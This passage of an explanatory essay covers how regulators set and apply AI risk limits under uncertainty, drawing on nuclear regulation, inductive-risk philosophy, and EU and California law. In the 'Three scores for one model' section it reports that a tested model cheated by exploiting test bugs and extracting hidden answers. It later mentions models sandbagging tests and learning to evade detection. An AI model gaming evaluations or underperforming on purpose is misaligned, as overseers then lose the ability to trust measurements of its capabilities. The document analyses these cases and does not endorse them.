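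No single probability for black fits both choices, so people who make them are not maximising expected utility. Ellsberg nevertheless considered the behaviour "deliberate and orderly". They prefer bets with known odds, a preference now called ambiguity aversion. The *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms* contains a rule that describes it:

ρ × (expected result on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst result),

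where ρ, between 0 and 1, represents confidence in the estimate. People choose the option with the highest total.

When applied to a frequency, the rule raises the best estimate to account for uncertainty. Suppose the best estimate for another model is 5 in 100,000, half the limit for Harm B, and the worst frequency the regulator considers possible is 1 in 1,000. With ρ at 0.95, the adjusted estimate is 9.75 in 100,000 and the model just passes, but with ρ at 0.9 it is 14.5 in 100,000 and the model fails.

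Later economists developed this into full theories of choice. In a 1989 model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them. A regulator unwilling to weigh frequencies up to 1 in 1,000 against one another would therefore assume a frequency of 1 in 1,000 for the invented model. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a milder version in 2005, in which a person weighs all the possibilities but gives extra weight to the bad ones. For example, the regulator could raise each possible frequency to the power 1.2, average the results and raise that average to the power 1/1.2. The second team's estimate would then count as 1.1 in 1,000, about twice its mean, while a frequency she knew exactly would be unchanged.

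### Whether extra caution counts ignorance twice

A defender of expected utility will object that the mean already accounts for uncertainty. Ignorance has raised the hypothetical model's estimated frequency from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 10,000, so a regulator who then adds a margin for uncertainty counts it twice. These adjustments can compound quickly. If she takes the 95th percentile and also demands a tenfold margin, she treats the model as though its frequency were 1 in 100, or 20 times the mean.

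Extra caution can also lead to more deaths. Suppose the regulator can license only one of two equally useful models. She estimates the first model's mean attack frequency at 5 in 100,000 from thin evidence, and she knows almost exactly that the second's frequency is 9 in 100,000. Under Ellsberg's rule with ρ at 0.9, she rejects the first and licenses the second. If her best estimates are right on average, a policy of choosing this way leads to nearly twice as many attacks as choosing the model with the lower estimate.

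The usual reply is that one probability cannot show how little evidence supports it. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* similarly objects that a single estimate hides both the range and the assumptions behind it. This is true, but it is mainly a reason to report more than one number. Someone who maximises expected utility can use the whole distribution to decide whether to wait for the research, without making the limit any stricter.

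The better argument for extra caution is that estimates based on little data may be wrong on average. When data are scarce, a developer who wants to release her model has more room to choose favourable assumptions, and experts' ranges are usually too narrow. Correcting for these faults doesn't count anything twice, because the reported mean leaves them out. It seems best to correct the estimate where possible, by widening the range or including a chance that the analysis is flawed, and then compare the corrected mean with the limit. Any further margin should cover something the corrected estimate still omits.

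### What nuclear regulators do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked on the same problem after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), its advisory committee proposed trial limits in 1980 and applied them to expected (mean) values. The committee expected independent estimates of the same risk to differ considerably and reasoned that a weighted average would reflect some of this uncertainty.

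Besides using the mean, the committee proposed two figures for each risk, a limit above which a plant would be unacceptable and a lower figure as a goal. It also set separate limits on how often fuel might melt and on the chance of a large release once it had. It separated these because nobody could show with very high confidence that melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and several failures at once. An AI regulator could similarly set one limit on how often dangerous requests get past the safeguards and another on how much help the model can give when they do.

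In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, also proposed limits for mean values. It added that more conservative estimates should be compared with higher limits, which is one way to avoid allowing for ignorance in both the estimate and the limit. The NRC's final policy of 1986 used the mean for the comparison. In its guidance on changes to a plant's licence, the NRC allows operators to add up the mean risks from different hazards, but considers it essential to recognise the uncertainties as well. It also expects a better analysis where a decision depends more on the result.

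AI regulators cannot simply copy this approach for Harm B, because Harm B is a deliberate attack and the NRC decided not to calculate a mean for events of that kind. According to the NRC history, the 1983 safety goals left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the commission saw no basis for measuring those risks. It intended to keep them very low in other ways.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

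Terje Aven, who had argued with Abrahamsen that authorities should set risk criteria, is among the researchers who want analysts to report the strength of their knowledge beside each probability. In 2009 he and Roger Flage proposed criteria for rating it. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts agree and people understand how the harm comes about. It is weak if one or more of these is seriously lacking. For the steps behind Harm B, a report might look like this:

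| Step | Strength of knowledge | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attempt an attack | Weak | Developers know little about who might try |
| Getting past the safeguards | Moderate | Testers can attempt it, but attackers keep adapting |
| Making a weapon with the model's help | Weak | The best trial used novices and older models |
| Killing at least 1,000 people | Moderate | There are a few past attacks to compare |

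Wilson and colleagues apply these ideas to AI and point out that an assessment can be good even when the knowledge behind it is weak. An analyst who is open about poor data may have done better work than one who has good data but conceals her assumptions. They suggest describing an uncertain probability as a range and comparing it with familiar events. For example, a probability between 25% and 50% lies between the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses and that of getting heads in a single toss. They also propose a standard "AI Risk Report Card", though its usefulness still needs testing.

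A rating of "weak" has no agreed numerical meaning, two analysts may disagree about when it applies, and a developer could simply call her own evidence strong. The ratings also do not determine what a regulator should do, but she can use them to decide what to investigate next. If the mean estimate is a thousandth of the limit, weak knowledge of one step may not matter, but if the mean is half the limit, she should investigate that step before approving the model.

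### Options between yes and no

Comparing an estimate with a limit can lead to steps other than approval or refusal. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine decisions alone. They suggest that crossing a limit could require a company to notify its board or the regulator, who might then be able to veto the release. It could also trigger deeper tests, including some by outsiders.

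More testing looks worthwhile for the invented model. Suppose a study could establish for certain whether the frequency was above or below the limit. There is a 79% chance that it would find the frequency below the limit, and the mean would then fall to about 1.5 in 100,000. Otherwise the mean would rise to about 2.4 in 1,000, and the regulator would have avoided a serious mistake. No real study could be so conclusive, but a less conclusive one could still change the decision. If it left the median unchanged and reduced the 95th percentile to 1 in 10,000, the mean would fall to 2.7 in 100,000 and the model would pass.

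The developer could also release the model in stages, starting with hospitals and laboratories whose staff she has checked. If the checks keep out 95% of the groups that might attempt an attack, and those who get in are no more capable than the rest, every frequency in the estimate falls by a factor of 20. The mean becomes 2.5 in 100,000 and the 95th percentile 5 in 100,000, so the model meets the limit on both measures. The 95% figure would need its own evidence, since the most capable groups may be the best at passing checks.

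A first stage of a release without an attack would prove almost nothing, but the developer could count attempts to get past the safeguards and learn which ones succeed. She should decide beforehand what result would make her stop. She also has to be able to stop, which is possible if the model runs on her own servers but not if she has published its weights. Even if she can withdraw the model, doing so helps only if a warning comes before the attack.

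Voin Joksimovic and L.F. O'Donnell of the reactor design company General Atomics had a similar idea in 1981. They proposed a research category for accidents that might injure the public and had estimated frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per reactor-year. Designers would build in ways to limit the effects of such an accident until further studies showed that it was insignificant. For AI, this would mean paying for protections such as stores of medicine while researchers were still working out how likely an attack was.

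### Signs that a comparison went wrong

A point estimate without a range is the easiest fault to spot. Readers cannot tell whether "1 in 100,000" is a median or a mean, and for the hypothetical model the two differ by a factor of 50. Such estimates are common. In the studies of AI hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of fairness results had no measure of variability.

Calculating with point estimates can also give the wrong mean. Multiplying the two filters' 10% failure rates did so because the filters might share a design flaw. Guidance on nuclear risk analysis from EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, includes identifying cases where point estimates are unsuitable.

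The developer may also have chosen the percentile after seeing the result. The invented model passes at the 75th percentile and fails at the 80th, and a company could make a respectable case for using either. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company could choose a low percentile to avoid regulation. They add that a provider could also treat a harm nobody has observed as having zero probability, which gives it a reason to collect as little data as possible. A regulator can guard against both by publishing the decision rule and the minimum amount of evidence before the analysis starts.

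A margin with no stated basis looks cautious, which makes it harder to judge. An estimate ten times below the limit may leave a generous margin or a wholly inadequate one, depending on the range of uncertainty and on whether the estimate is a median or a mean. The developer should name the errors that the margin covers and explain why they are unlikely to exceed a factor of ten. Without this explanation, a later developer with much weaker evidence may copy the same factor.

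## How factual and value uncertainty affect each other

Factual and value questions can't be completely separated, even if officials choose the limit, scientists estimate the risk, and someone compares the two numbers. Scientists make choices during an estimate that depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. The estimate also affects whether a disagreement about values makes any difference to the decision.

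### The argument from inductive risk

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, not only when they choose what to study. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared a test for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient in a drug with a test for faulty belt buckles. Evidence good enough for selling the buckles might not be good enough for selling the drug. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

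The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists run this risk well before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists classified the same liver slides for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, counting a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree and decided by majority vote, and the new count led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

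A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all malignant will make it look more dangerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists often helps, because their errors then affect dosed and undosed animals equally. It could not fully work here, because the heavily dosed livers showed visible signs of poisoning and contained most of the doubtful growths.

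The scientists also disagreed about what the counts meant. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which could mean the dose was safe. But with only 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected an increase of one percentage point. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

Doctors who review the invented model's answers for Harm A, serious injury from wrong medical advice, face the same problem as the pathologists. Suppose that 3 million test conversations contain six answers that only some of the doctors consider dangerous, and none that all of them do. (All figures for this model are illustrative.) If the developer counts the six as safe, the upper bound on dangerous answers is one in a million, which just meets the target in the earlier example. If she counts them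 as dangerous, even her best estimate is two in a million, and the model misses the target.

### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from Rudner's argument. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe decides for both of them and cannot suit both. If she gives them the probability, each can decide separately.

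An analyst following Jeffrey's advice would report the whole range of possible frequencies for Harm B, the attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and let the regulator choose between the mean and a percentile. This is good practice and keeps one large value judgement out of the estimate.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and that she had to decide her evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. Jeffrey answered that she need not accept that hypothesis either. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He admitted that these difficulties might defeat his view, though he did not think they would show that Rudner was right.

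Douglas's examples lead to a more practical objection. By the time an analyst calculates a probability, someone has already decided which growths were tumours. A regulator who sees only the result cannot reverse that decision and may not know that anyone made it. The analyst could give each doubtful growth its own probability, but she could hardly do the same for every choice in a long study. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele also defends Rudner's conclusion, arguing that science advisers must make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons.

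Some researchers still think risk assessment can be free of values. Brian MacGillivray argued in 2019 that the argument from inductive risk does not apply to risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument but reply that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Values can influence an estimate without reducing it to its author's preferences. Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but she doesn't accept wanting a claim to be true as a reason to believe it. She adds that there is little point in weighing the consequences of an error when its chance is tiny. It seems best for analysts to report probabilities where they can and to list the choices that changed their result most, with the result each alternative would have given. The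 developer in the example would then report both zero and six dangerous answers.

### Three scores for one model

A measurement from June 2026 shows how much one such choice can matter. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, by METR's definition, which covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

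| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of the three figures is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already released, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research.

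Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a test score supports a conclusion only with further assumptions. Researchers should therefore first say what they want to infer, then state the assumptions this requires and look for evidence for and against them. On this approach, researchers would use the three scores largely to answer different questions. Someone who wants to know how much work the model will complete within the rules should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what it could do if it did not cheat might treat attempts that involved cheating as missing data, but METR would then have no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model can get a passing score by any means, but not that it could do a month's work where there is no hidden answer to find.

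The choice of scoring rule therefore depends mainly on what METR is trying to measure. Values matter because someone has to choose what to measure, and because which rule is cautious depends on the decision being made. A company buying a coding assistant is cautious if it counts cheating as failure, since this guards against paying for a model that can't do the work. For a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities, the same rule is the least cautious of the three, because it may make the model look less capable than it is. Like Jeffrey's doctor and vet, the company and the regulator each need their own verdict from the same evidence.

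Testers also have to decide whether an unusual shortcut counts as cheating. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to risky decisions, while one that is too strict can restrict useful models and make people less likely to trust the test when a real danger appears.

METR published all three figures, much as Jeffrey would have recommended, but it also had to interpret the cheating. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggests OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator who thinks a model that cheats in tests will also cheat in hospitals could find the same evidence alarming.

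### When research can change the decision

The second team's lognormal estimate for Harm B had a median of 1 in 100,000 a year, a mean of 5 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 1,000. The table compares these illustrative figures with three possible yearly limits:

| Figure from the estimate | Limit of 1 in 100 | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Pass | Pass | Fail |
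| Mean | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 95th percentile | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The choice of figure affects the decision only at the middle limit, so officials who have agreed on a limit of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million don't need to argue about which figure to use.

If research cut the 95th percentile to 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the mean would fall to 2.7 in 100,000 and all three figures would be within the middle limit. The results for the other two limits would not change.

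The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do if she learns something before deciding. To calculate it for the invented model, suppose that the model brings a net benefit of $10 million a year, leaving Harm B aside, and that the regulator allows release if the expected annual loss from attacks is smaller than this. If an attack would cost society $100 billion, the regulator should limit the annual probability of an attack to $10 million divided by $100 billion, or 1 in 10,000. An official who put the loss at $1 billion would set the limit at 1 in 100, and one who put it at $10 trillion, perhaps because she gives great weight to future generations, would set it at 1 in a million.

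If the regulator has to decide now, and an attack would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is 5 in 10,000 × $100 billion, or $50 million a year, so she refuses. As before, a perfect study has a 79% chance of finding the frequency below her limit, which would lower the mean to about 1.5 in 100,000. Release would then bring an expected loss of $1.5 million and a net gain of $8.5 million. In the other cases she still refuses and gains nothing. The study is therefore worth 79% × $8.5 million, or about $6.7 million for each year that the model would be in use. The same calculation for the other officials gives:

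| Loss from an attack | Limit | Decision without a study | Yearly value of a perfect study |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | Release | $0.25 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | Refuse | $6.7 million |
| $10 trillion | 1 in a million | Refuse | $1.3 million |

Research is worth most at the middle limit because a plausible result could change the decision. At a limit of 1 in 100, the study has less than a 1% chance of finding the model too dangerous. At a limit of 1 in a million, the true frequency has about a 21% chance of meeting the limit, but a real study could hardly show that it does, because the chance of a flaw in the study would matter more than its result. The $1.3 million is therefore an upper bound, and real research on that question would be worth far less.

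Research would probably not settle a disagreement between the officials in the first and last rows. Unless it showed that the frequency was above 1 in 100 or below one in a million, one would still allow release and the other refuse it. They would have to agree on how bad an attack is, or on a fair way to decide despite their disagreement.

Better evidence can even make a disagreement matter when it did not before. The official who thought the limit of 1 in 10,000 was ten times too lenient would set it at 1 in 100,000. While the mean is 5 in 10,000, the model exceeds both her limit and her colleagues', so they all refuse it. Once research lowers the mean to 2.7 in 100,000, the model meets their limit but not hers, so they disagree about whether to accept it.

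### When one dispute passes for the other

Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values can both lead to the same argument about whether to release a model, so people can mistake one for the other or use one to hide the other. Doubt about the facts is a convenient reason to put off a choice about values. For example, a minister who doesn't want to choose between a developer and the people its model endangers can order another study, even if no likely result would change the decision. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", and cigarette makers spent decades answering calls for regulation with calls for more research.

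People can also cite a high risk estimate to defend a strict limit that they support for moral reasons. Someone may believe that no company should expose strangers to a risk of mass death without their consent, but cite the highest estimate she can find because she expects officials to pay more attention to a number than to a principle. If a better study produces a lower estimate, she looks for faults in the study. Her opponents then accuse her of ignoring the evidence, and nobody discusses whether consent is required.

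A technical choice can conceal a value judgement even when nobody intends it. Two analysts might both accept the second team's estimate but have different motives, which Gasiola and colleagues describe. One wants to err on the side of caution, and so might report the 95th percentile, 1 in 1,000. The other wants to spare companies unnecessary regulation, and so might report the 5th percentile, 1 in 10 million. They would then seem to disagree about the facts by a factor of 10,000.

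The dispute over Amazon's face-recognition service, which Dobbe and colleagues examined, also involved a choice of this kind, namely where to set the confidence threshold for a match. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for but also produces more false matches. The right setting depends partly on how bad it is to mistake an innocent person for a suspect, and Amazon's engineers had no special authority to judge that.

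A regulator can separate disputes about facts from disputes about values by asking each side, before any new research, which result would change its mind. If a developer would still want to release the model at a frequency of 1 in 100, and a critic would still object at 1 in a million, they disagree about values. If both would change their minds at some frequency that the research could plausibly find, the research is worth considering. Either side may answer insincerely, but a written answer is awkward to abandon later. The regulator still has to judge each estimate on its evidence, because someone with a strong motive for citing a number may be right about it.

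### Who has to prove what

Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The invented model has a 79% chance of meeting the limit of 1 in 10,000. A developer who had to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit couldn't release it. A regulator who had to show with 95% confidence that it breaches the limit couldn't stop the release, because the chance of a breach is only 21%. The same is true of any model with a chance of compliance between 5% and 95%.

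*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two positions on this question. Righetti argues that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, it might answer questions about biology but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends tests that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public that a model is risky enough to justify steps such as a pause in development. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk sectors commonly do.

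Both positions have difficulties. A model that recognises a test may do badly on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than Righetti's argument assumes. A test may also convince everyone of the danger only after a dangerous model is in use. On the other side, the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Requiring developers to prove safety with near certainty may amount to a ban, and supporters of the rule should then defend it as one.

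The better argument for placing the burden on developers is that they hold most of the evidence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR says it did not change its conclusions after the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Developers who bear the burden have a reason to investigate their models and disclose the results. They also have a reason to investigate in the most favourable way, so someone independent has to check their work.

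The regulator can also leave the burden of proof on the developer but lower the standard. If she requires 75% confidence instead of 95%, the hypothetical model passes.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

The precautionary principle has many versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures, but they may still weigh costs. Stronger versions forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Gasiola and colleagues note that in EU law the principle has helped to justify preventive measures under scientific uncertainty on the basis of a risk assessment, so fear alone would not justify such measures.

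The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected, most fully in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because precautions create risks of their own. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that delays a new drug leaves some patients untreated. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

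His objection applies to the invented model. Releasing it risks Harm B, but refusing it would mean 50 more serious injuries a year, since in the earlier example 150 people a year were seriously injured without the model and 100 with it. A principle that forbids any serious unproven risk would therefore forbid both release and refusal. It would also forbid delaying release by a year, because patients would go without the model for that year and it might still be unsafe afterwards.

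Defenders of precaution have replied by making the principle more specific. The philosopher Daniel Steel argued in 2015 that a regulator should use only a version that does not also forbid the precaution it recommends. For example, she could apply the principle only to credible threats to at least 1,000 lives. It would then count against releasing the invented model but not against refusing it, because the 50 injuries from refusal do not meet that threshold. But if someone produced credible evidence that the model could help stop a pandemic, refusal would also threaten thousands of lives. She would then have to compare the two threats using the estimates the principle was supposed to let her avoid.

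Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006, under which a decision-maker should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if she has no reliable probabilities, she cares little about what she could gain above that outcome, and the other options have possible outcomes she cannot accept.

Gardiner's conditions address Jeffrey's complaint, made fifty years earlier, that nobody had explained when extreme caution is right. Jeffrey accepted that it sometimes is, but thought that always preparing for the worst made sense only if nature were hostile to human wishes. That objection is weaker for Harm B than for most risks, because attackers look for the weakest point, although they often lack the skill to exploit it.

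Sunstein supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so he and Gardiner are closer than their disagreement over the general principle suggests. Gardiner's second condition is the hardest to meet for a widely used AI model. If the regulator refused the hypothetical model, people would lose its medical advice. Someone with a good doctor nearby may care little about that loss, but a patient who lives a day's journey from any clinic may care a great deal. The regulator cannot apply the rule until she has decided how much that patient's loss should count.

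## How current laws and company frameworks set their limits

The invented limit for Harm B, the attack that kills at least 1,000 people, is 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the AI laws, codes and company frameworks discussed below sets a limit that specifies both a harm and a probability. They differ in what they count, who chooses the limit, how they allow for ignorance and what happens when a model exceeds it.

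The table compares four of them. The AI Act is binding EU law, adopted in 2024. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the Act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds. SB 53 is a California law from 2025.

| Standard | What it counts | Who chooses the limit | Allowance for ignorance | If a model exceeds the limit |
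|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from "high-risk" systems | The provider | Repeated review; tests against thresholds set beforehand | The provider must reduce the risk |
| Code of Practice | Large-scale risks from the most advanced general-purpose models | The provider, with written reasons | A safety margin of no stated size | The provider must not go ahead until the risk is acceptable |
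| Seoul commitments | "Severe" risks | The company | None specified | The company has promised not to develop or deploy the model |
| SB 53 | Single incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The company | None specified | Whatever the company's own framework says, with fines for breaking it |

In all four cases the company decides how much risk is acceptable, although it would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Under the AI Act an authority can challenge the company's reasoning, but the Act sets no numerical limit on risk to judge it against.

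### "Acceptable" in the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must manage risks so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement or how, but it will usually be the provider, because most providers may certify their own systems. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

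The Commission's original draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more safeguard. In the earlier example, an extra check on the invented model's answers in poorly handled languages cost $100 million, and another cost $1 billion. Read literally, "as far as possible" requires both, and whatever check comes next. (All figures for the invented model are illustrative.)

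The phrase came from the EU's medical device rules, where the Commission had insisted on reading it literally. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let manufacturers take costs into account. The organisations that certify devices then complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, manufacturers could show they had done enough by following the "state of the art", which seems to mean little more than good industry practice.

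Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, under which risks had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". In the law of negligence, a reasonable precaution depends on how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precaution costs and how much it reduces the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives, but nobody sets one because it would make driving much less useful. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged that a company could use such balancing to favour cheap safeguards. They proposed to weight the balance towards safety, for example by adopting Britain's ALARP principle, and to involve regulators and the people affected.

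The final text is a compromise that requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", but covers only risks they can "reasonably" mitigate through design or information. It omits the word "reasonably" before "judged" and the Parliament's reference to consulting outside experts and stakeholders. A safety check that costs $1 billion may be technically feasible, so a provider that refuses to install it still can't be sure it has complied.

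The article also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which helps prevent providers from choosing a threshold after seeing the results. But a provider could comply by setting a threshold of 95% of test cases classified correctly, which is little help in estimating how many people the other 5% will injure.

### The Code's margin

A general-purpose chat assistant usually falls outside Article 9, but a very advanced one comes under the Act's separate rules for "systemic risk". The Code explains how to comply with those rules. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs say they wrote the Code assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them.

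Each signatory must divide a risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what models can do, and explain which tiers are acceptable and with which safeguards. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". The signatory must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier. Decisions to develop, release or use a model then depend on whether the risks are acceptable, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

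The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin has to allow for a model that improves after assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory knowledge, and a model scores 50%. If better prompts typically add 8 points and new software tools another 5, the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier.

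That margin is better than a round number because it has a stated basis. However, the Code does not specify its size, so a signatory who expects only 5 points of improvement can treat the same model as below the tier. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully, and signatories are expected to consider current trends when identifying them. An AI Office with enough skilled staff could challenge a company's assumptions about these trends. The chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

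### Why a death toll is not a risk threshold

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. A draft federal bill that Anthropic proposed in October 2026 uses the same casualty and damage thresholds.

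These figures specify how large a disaster must be to count, but not the highest acceptable probability of one. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 100 million chance. Both could cause a disaster large enough to meet the definition. The word "material" probably excludes the second model, but it does not specify where the limit lies between those two probabilities. To turn the definition into a risk threshold, a legislator would have to add a maximum probability, such as 1 in 10,000 a year.

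The definition also leaves out some large harms. A product that killed 40 people every week in separate incidents would kill more than 2,000 a year without any single incident reaching 50 deaths. Harm A, serious injury from wrong medical advice, falls outside the definition even if one faulty update injures 10,000 people, because bad advice is not one of the three kinds of incident it covers.

SB 53 lets the largest developers set their own limits but requires them to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. California can fine these developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the fines give developers a reason to promise less.

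### Why developers set capability thresholds

The amount of computation used to train a model is the easiest thing to measure about it. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code's chairs warn that hundreds of models may pass this threshold within a few years, far more than the handful it was meant to cover. Koessler and colleagues recommend using computation only as a first filter, to decide which models need closer examination.

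Capabilities are a better guide to danger, and developers can test them before release. Risk is harder to estimate, partly because neither companies nor governments have all the information. Companies know how customers use their models, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that, for now, decisions should be based mainly on capability thresholds.

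Companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. Such thresholds may be too strict where attackers face other obstacles, and too lenient where they face few. Thresholds for biological capabilities may also allow a very different amount of risk than those for cyber capabilities, without anyone intending it.

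Under the 2024 proposal, the company or regulator first chooses a risk threshold, then builds a risk model and uses it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. In the earlier risk model for Harm B, one group a year attempts an attack, with a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 5% chance that a finished weapon kills at least 1,000 people. Let *x* be the chance that the AI model's help lets the group make a weapon it otherwise could not. The yearly frequency of attacks that kill at least 1,000 people is then 1 × 0.1 × *x* × 0.05, which reaches 1 in 10,000 when *x* is 2%.

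A model above 2% needs stronger safeguards, and the same equation shows how strong:

| Chance that the help makes a weapon possible | Most that safeguards may let through, if the limit applies to the median | If the limit applies to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 3% |
| 2% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.06% |

The last column is stricter because this risk model's mean is nearly seven times its median. A developer who says only that her model is "below the capability threshold" may have used either column. She also needs a test that shows whether *x* is 1% or 10%, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that such a test would be hard to find.

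Koessler and colleagues want the calculation to inform the capability threshold without determining it. A company might keep a threshold that is too lenient according to the estimate if the capability is very useful or the estimate is poor. This is sensible while estimates are as uncertain as those for Harm B, but it gives a company with a valuable product an easy way to ignore the result. Having to explain any departure in writing would make this harder.

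### What a scoring of company frameworks found

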